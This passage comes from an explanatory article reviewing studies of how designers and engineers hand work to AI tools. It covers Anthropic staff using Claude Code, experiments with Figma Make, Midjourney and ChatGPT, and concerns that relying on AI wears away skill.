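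The staff gradually learned to give Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, boring, or unimportant enough that rough code would do. One usually didn't use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, and another worked alone when explaining the background would take too long. The staff kept high-level planning and decisions that needed "taste" for themselves, but many said this boundary kept changing. In the records, designing or planning code rose from 1.0 percent of Claude Code use in February to 9.9 percent in August, and building new features rose from 14.3 to 36.9 percent.

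The staff also interrupted the agent less. The longest run of actions Claude took without a person's input rose from an average of 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August, and the number of messages a person sent it per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This is an observed change in delegation, which the painter study lacks. But more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Some also occasionally solved problems by hand to keep their skills, even when they knew Claude could solve them.

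These figures come from a company that studied its own staff using its own product. The answers weren't anonymous, and people who felt strongly about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Staff said they used Claude for 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, but they gave the earlier figure from memory. The records don't depend on memory, but they show only each activity's share of the total, so planning's share could have grown partly because people did less of something else with Claude. The agent also improved between February and August, so it's unclear from the records how much of the change came from the staff's growing experience.

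Anthropic's newer data on coding sessions showed that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while use moved towards whole jobs, such as running code, analysing data and writing documents. Designers' use may not change in the same way. Engineers can trust AI with a little more at a time because a test will usually show whether the last step was safe. P14 has no such test for her base colours, so after years of using AI she still goes over every picture by hand.

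## Do designers hand over the parts where AI helps?

Judging by the few experiments that have measured the results, designers only sometimes hand over the parts where AI helps. In one experiment, professional designers produced more original work when they used AI to look for ideas, which many designers prefer to do by hand. In another, interface designers saved no time when they used AI to change the colours of a screen, a chore most people would expect them to hand over. The best choice also depends on what a designer wants from AI, since a tool that makes her pictures more original may also make her slower.

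### Time: three changes to an app

Speed was the Milan students' main reason for using AI, and it is the easiest benefit to measure. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (September 2026) reports a randomised experiment with Figma Make. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers took part, all with at least two years' experience. Half of each group had access to Make, and the other half edited by hand.

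Everyone made the same three changes to a social media app, in the same order:

1. Turn a light screen into a dark-mode version.
2. Add a "Help & Support" option to the settings menu.
3. Build a panel of comments that opens when the user clicks an icon.

Participants copied a picture of a finished design, and a moderator stopped the clock when their version matched it. Those with Make could also correct its work by hand. The table shows the time Make saved, in minutes and seconds, with the standard error in brackets. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

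| Task | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 1:21 lost (1:06) | 3:13 saved (1:43) |
| Menu option | 1:10 saved (1:00) | 4:34 saved (1:35) |
| Comment panel | 7:41 saved (2:47) | 15:00 saved (4:33) |
| All three | 7:30 saved (3:49) | 22:46 saved (5:17) |

Across both groups, with the three tasks weighted equally, Make cut task time by about 20 percent. Nearly all of the designers' saving came from the comment panel, which they finished 26 percent faster. Their total saving of 17 percent is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), with a plausible range of about one second to 15 minutes. In a simpler model of the same data, the estimated saving is about three minutes, with a range from four minutes lost to ten minutes saved. The researchers therefore conclude that Make didn't reliably save designers time overall.

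The times cover only completed tasks, which matters mostly for the product managers, since designers completed each task at least 90 percent of the time. Only 56 percent of the product managers finished the comment panel, and access to Make raised their chance of finishing it by 38 percentage points. Those who finished it without Make were probably the most capable, so the comparison of times may understate how much Make helped.

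Everyone built the comment panel last, after practising on two smaller tasks. Designers with Make may have saved time on it because the task was complicated, as the researchers suggest, or because they had learned how to prompt Make. Make also sometimes failed to produce an editable design, which slowed them down. Figma's newer agent works directly on the canvas and might avoid some of these failures, but the experiment didn't include it.

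A more serious limit is that participants knew exactly what the result should look like. For the café's designer, this is like building the website from a drawing the owner has already approved. The experiment doesn't show how long she would take to reach that drawing with AI, or whether it would be a good one. No independent judges rated the quality of the work. Twenty percent of participants with Make called their designs much better than what they could normally make in Figma, compared with 2 percent of those without it, but this difference came from the product managers. Designers with Make did not rate the quality of their work or the ease of the tasks significantly higher than designers without it.

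### More creative, no more useful

An advertisement is harder to judge than a dark-mode screen because there is no right answer to copy. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people, mostly students and recent graduates with some graphic design experience. Each had 25 minutes to make one or two social media advertisements with ChatGPT, which generated pictures using DALL-E 3, and another 25 minutes to do the same without AI. Half started with AI.

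The advertisements promoted the website of a real university research group. Five members of the group acted as clients and judged all 105 advertisements, while 155 online volunteers judged ten each. Nobody judging knew which designs involved AI. Clients and volunteers both found the AI-supported advertisements more creative, with estimated effects of 0.81 and 0.90. But the estimated effect on usefulness was 0.02 for the clients, who predicted how well each advertisement would perform, and 0.00 for the volunteers, who said whether they would click on it. The standard errors were 0.16 and 0.11, so having too few judges is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference.

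Clients also thought the AI-supported advertisements represented their group no better than the others. They liked the bright colours and the variety of children in the pictures, but called several designs "too busy" and found some text illegible. One client was disturbed by the way an apparent adult had a hand on a child in one picture.

Fu and colleagues call this a decoupling of novelty and usefulness, the two qualities that most definitions of creativity require. Part of the novelty may be a fault, because judges recorded how unconventional a design was by saying whether they found it "weird", a quality few clients would value. When the 36 designers chose their own best advertisement, 17 chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without it.

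Asking people what they would click is also a poor substitute for measuring what they do click. Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which banner advertisements designed by AI alone drew more clicks than those made by people. This doesn't directly contradict their result, since their experiment tested beginners working with a chatbot, but it suggests that judges can miss some of what makes an advertisement work.

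The researchers also tested the designers' own creative thinking right after each session. The designers listed unusual uses for everyday objects, a common test of producing many different ideas, and solved anagrams, a test of finding one correct answer. Overall, using AI had no significant effect on either score, or on mood or confidence. The 12 people who had never used AI for design listed more uses after the AI session (14.3 on average, against 12.5), in more categories, but the 24 with experience did not. With so few people and so many comparisons, chance could easily produce that result. Fu and colleagues suggest that the benefit fades as people get used to the tools, but they compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

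### Help with ideas, trouble with finishing

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, in the journal Information Systems Research, reports two experiments that, unlike the two above, show at which stage AI helps. In the laboratory experiment, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. The researchers treated the 84 who were studying design as experts. Everyone first developed ideas and then turned one into a finished poster. The researchers randomly assigned each student to have an image generator for the ideas, the finishing, both or neither. Three professional designers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, scored the work from 1 to 7 for novelty, relevance and complexity.

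Students who used AI for ideas scored 76 percent higher for novelty, 97 percent higher for complexity and 24 percent higher for relevance. The gains were about the same for design and non-design students. The researchers had expected AI to make this stage faster, but it added four to eight minutes.

Students from outside design improved their posters more when they used AI to finish them, and took no longer. Design students gained no significant improvement from it and took about 12 minutes (57 percent) longer.

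The second experiment used the same setup with 120 working designers, who made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income region. They used Midjourney V6.1, a far better image generator than the Stable Diffusion V1.1 that the students had. The table compares the novelty of their work with that of professionals who had no AI. The first two columns are the researchers' figures, and their sum is the approximate lead of the finished design.

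| When the professionals had AI | Novelty of the ideas | Further change while finishing | Approximate lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ideas only | +2.71 | -1.08 | +1.63 |
| For finishing only | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.60 (not significant) | +0.88 |
| For both | +2.64 | -1.05 | +1.59 |

During the finishing stage, professionals who used AI for ideas lost about 40 percent of their early lead in the judges' ratings. This is probably because the judges had first compared Midjourney pictures with rough sketches, and a finished picture looks more elaborate than a sketch whatever the idea behind it. The remaining lead of about 1.6 points is still large on a seven-point scale, and using AI for finishing as well did not increase it.

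AI didn't save the professionals time either. Those who used it for ideas spent about 12 minutes longer on that stage, and those who used it only for finishing spent 14.6 minutes longer on finishing. But those who had AI in both stages spent only 6.5 minutes longer on finishing, which was not a significant difference. The main difficulty may therefore be using a generator on a picture begun by hand.

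The researchers blame expertise fixation, the tendency of experts to stick to methods that have worked before. They compare it to strong chess players who see a familiar five-move win and miss a three-move one. In video recordings, professionals who used AI only for finishing made more revisions than those without it (16.3 against 13.0). These AI users also reported a bigger departure from their normal routine.

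The same recordings also fit another explanation, that designers have too little control over what the tools produce. Professionals usually want a precise result, which is hard to describe in a request, so they would make many revisions however open they were to new methods. A beginner could accept whatever looked good. Training could help if the experts' habits are the problem, but if the problem is poor control, they need better tools.

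The size of the benefit for ideas is also uncertain, because the researchers count complexity as part of creativity. That measure suits a detailed poster, but a logo that will be printed on a paper cup should be simple, and clutter was one of the main complaints from Fu and colleagues' clients.

A designer who makes a more original picture with AI has not necessarily had more ideas. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, by Mehta, describes a 2024 experiment in which people who saw AI images while looking for ideas became more fixated. Their own ideas were fewer, less varied and less original than those of people without AI. In the Information Systems Research experiments, professionals with AI tried out 3.7 ideas on average, compared with 1.9 without it. Both results can be true if AI supplies the extra ideas while the person contributes fewer. In that case, AI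 may suit a designer who wants one striking poster, but a designer who is trying to work out what she thinks might do better to draw first.

*Fixation by Design*, an essay in Harvard Design Magazine, describes a way to combine sketching with AI. In a Harvard course in spring 2026, students first sketched their ideas on a markerboard, and an AI tool then turned the drawings into models of landforms for a plaza.

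### Interfaces by five tools and one person

For interfaces, AI seems to do about as well as a competent person. In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) gave five AI design tools, including Lovable and Google's Stitch, the same one-sentence request for a desktop program that suggests teaching activities for autistic students. A researcher with experience in interface design made five versions without AI. Then 92 students, nearly all in computer science, scored the ten designs without knowing who or what had made them.

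The scale ran from -3 to 3, with scores between -0.8 and 0.8 counted as neutral. The best AI design scored 0.72 and the best human one 0.70. The five AI designs averaged 0.43 and the five human ones 0.37, a trivial difference. Participants found both kinds clear and easy to use, but unexciting.

Romero and colleagues conclude that AI tools tend to reproduce familiar patterns, but their figures give little reason to blame AI in particular. On a scale from conventional to inventive, AI designs averaged -0.40 and human designs -0.52. A settings menu probably should look familiar anyway. Creators who complain that AI output looks generic are mostly talking about pictures, where sameness does more harm.

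One person made all the human designs in the comparison, so the result reflects that person's ability as much as that of designers in general. The students also saw only still screens, which can look fine even if the interface is hard to use. The comparison still supports using AI for a first version of an ordinary screen, but it gives no reason to expect a distinctive one.

### Where the common choices fit the results

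The table compares what designers commonly do with what these experiments measured. For several sub-tasks there is little or nothing to compare.

| Sub-task | Common choice | What researchers measured | Does the choice fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and summaries | Hand over | Neither time nor quality, in these experiments | Unknown |
| Framing the problem | Use AI for part of it | No evidence that language models help | Probably not |
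| Finding ideas | Students often use AI, many professionals don't | More novel pictures, but more time, and perhaps fewer ideas of the designer's own | Depends on the aim |
| Changing the colours of a screen | Varies | No time saved for designers | Not if the aim is speed |
| Interactive prototypes | Increasingly hand over | Designers 26 percent faster on the most complex task | Yes |
| Finishing a picture | Professionals keep it | No gain for professionals, who took longer, but better work from beginners | Yes, for professionals |
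| Production files | Willing to hand over | Nothing, in these experiments | Unknown |

The entry on framing rests on an experiment by Shin and colleagues, *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, which *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* cites. The experiment concerns one way of helping people see a problem differently, whereas about two-thirds of designers in the survey by phase used AI somewhere in Define, often to sort their findings. Using AI may be sensible for sorting, but it looks less sensible if designers also expect AI to notice that passers-by take the café for a bakery.

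How much a person hands over also matters within a sub-task. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes research by Chen and Chan, who had people write advertisements with a language model. The advertisements drew more clicks when writers used the model to polish their text than when they let it create the text, and the difference was greatest for non-experts. This may not hold for pictures, since beginners in the Information Systems Research experiments gained from AI throughout. But a designer writing her presentation to the owner would do well to write the first draft herself.

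General research on people working with AI also gives little support to the idea that more help is always better. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI and human skill, covers a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and concludes that combining people with AI doesn't guarantee a better result than either could achieve alone. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and many tested decisions rather than creative work.

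Some of these results may already be out of date. Illegible text was one of the clients' complaints, and newer image generators write text much more legibly than DALL-E 3 (2023) and Midjourney V6.1 (2024). They may also follow a brief more closely. In the student experiment, relevance rose far less than novelty, but among professionals with the better generator, the two rose by similar amounts (2.3 and 2.7 points). The participants and the task also differed, so the generator may not explain all of the difference.

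Professionals' trouble with finishing has lasted longer. They had it with Stable Diffusion V1.1 and again with Midjourney V6.1, although the pictures had improved enormously in between. Both tools generate a whole picture from a written request. Agents that edit a designer's own file, such as Adobe's, might remove much of the rework. A designer who gave up on using AI for finishing in 2024 has good reason to try again with one of these agents, but less reason to try another tool that generates whole pictures from text.

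### Does handing over routine work wear away skill?

A choice that saves time this week could still be a mistake if it leaves the designer less able to do the work later. The argument is that designers learn to see what is wrong with a layout by making many layouts, and much of that practice comes from routine work, which is also the easiest work to give to AI. The designer still has to judge the AI's output, which takes the skill she built through routine work. If she stops practising, she becomes worse at checking the work she has handed over.

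The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. An operator who takes over only when a machine fails gets no practice at doing so. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies this history to design, using more than 120 articles by user experience practitioners and 62 Reddit posts. Practitioners hoped AI would relieve them of repetitive work but worried about relying on it too much and losing basic skills. This shows that the worry exists, but the researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and people who write articles about AI and design are probably not typical designers.

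Mehta, who works at the technology company Arlo, says some colleagues couldn't explain what was wrong with an AI-generated layout, although she thinks they would have seen the problem immediately in their own work. She adds that people praise polished output regardless of what the designer contributed, so she gets no warning if her skills slip. She expects junior designers to be affected most, since they may accept layouts they have never learned to make.

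These are one practitioner's observations, without counts or a comparison group. Someone else's layout is harder to diagnose than one's own, whether a person or a machine made it. Still, the experiments in Information Systems Research give some support to the worry about juniors. Beginners' finished work improved most with AI, and beginners also most need the practice. A studio that gave its juniors AI for finishing would get better posters right away, but it might have fewer good designers in ten years.

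Direct measurements from design are few and brief. Fu and colleagues found no overall change in creative thinking after 25 minutes with AI, which is far too little time for a skill to decay. In the laboratory experiment, people who lost access to ChatGPT also lost their creative advantage. This shows that they hadn't learned to keep the advantage without ChatGPT, but not that they had become worse than before.

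*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) tested 36 students who first designed without AI and then revised their work, some of them with it. The effect of AI on their designs was too uncertain to interpret, at 0.58 standard deviations (range -0.48 to 1.64). The general creative confidence of the students who used AI fell by 0.54 standard deviations compared with those who did not (range -1.07 to -0.02). Mehta fears that AI makes designers overconfident, but here it seems to have lowered their confidence. The fall is only just significant, however, and a change in confidence does not show a change in skill.

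The stronger evidence comes from other fields, and none of it concerns design. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several studies of what people can do without AI after they have used it:

- In an experiment with high-school students, unrestricted AI improved their results while they practised mathematics but lowered them afterwards, when they worked alone. A tutor that guided them in steps avoided most of the harm.
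- Among 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, those who adopted AI got better homework marks and worse marks in closed-book exams.
- Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies without AI before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4 percent of those without it afterwards.

The first of these is closest to the deskilling argument about juniors, since the students were still learning what the AI did for them. The colonoscopy result is closer to the argument about experts, but it compares different patients at different times (795 examinations before and 648 after), so something other than the AI may explain part of the fall. The AI also wasn't generative; it only marked suspicious areas on a screen. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that results like these don't establish lasting loss of skill.

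Some designers reply that they are learning new skills in exchange. They spend more time directing, selecting and correcting, and they have to put into words what they used to work out by sketching. *Vibe to Code* (2026), a small study of senior designers who used AI, gives this reply weak support. The designers who used AI successfully tended to blame a bad result on how they had expressed themselves, and treated the output as a starting point. A less successful designer, who also used AI least often, blamed the tool and expected it to understand what they meant. Explaining an intention may therefore be a skill that improves with practice. But all of these designers had spent more than ten years learning to design without AI, so the study can't show whether beginners could acquire the new skills without the old ones.

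Mehta accepts that editing is a skill but thinks it can't replace the separate skill of making things. Film critics may be a counterexample, since they never operate a camera, but they do watch a great many films. A junior designer who approves the first palette she sees isn't getting even that kind of practice.

The argument also applies more to some routine tasks than to others. Converting the café's logo into the cup printer's format teaches a designer little about what makes a logo good, so she risks little by handing it over. Trying the logo in a dozen palettes is just as repetitive, but she learns something about colour each time. An experienced designer has probably learned most of this already and can let AI make the palettes. A junior would be wiser to mix several herself before asking AI for more. Mehta similarly suggests that design tools should prompt designers for a rough drawing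 before generating anything.
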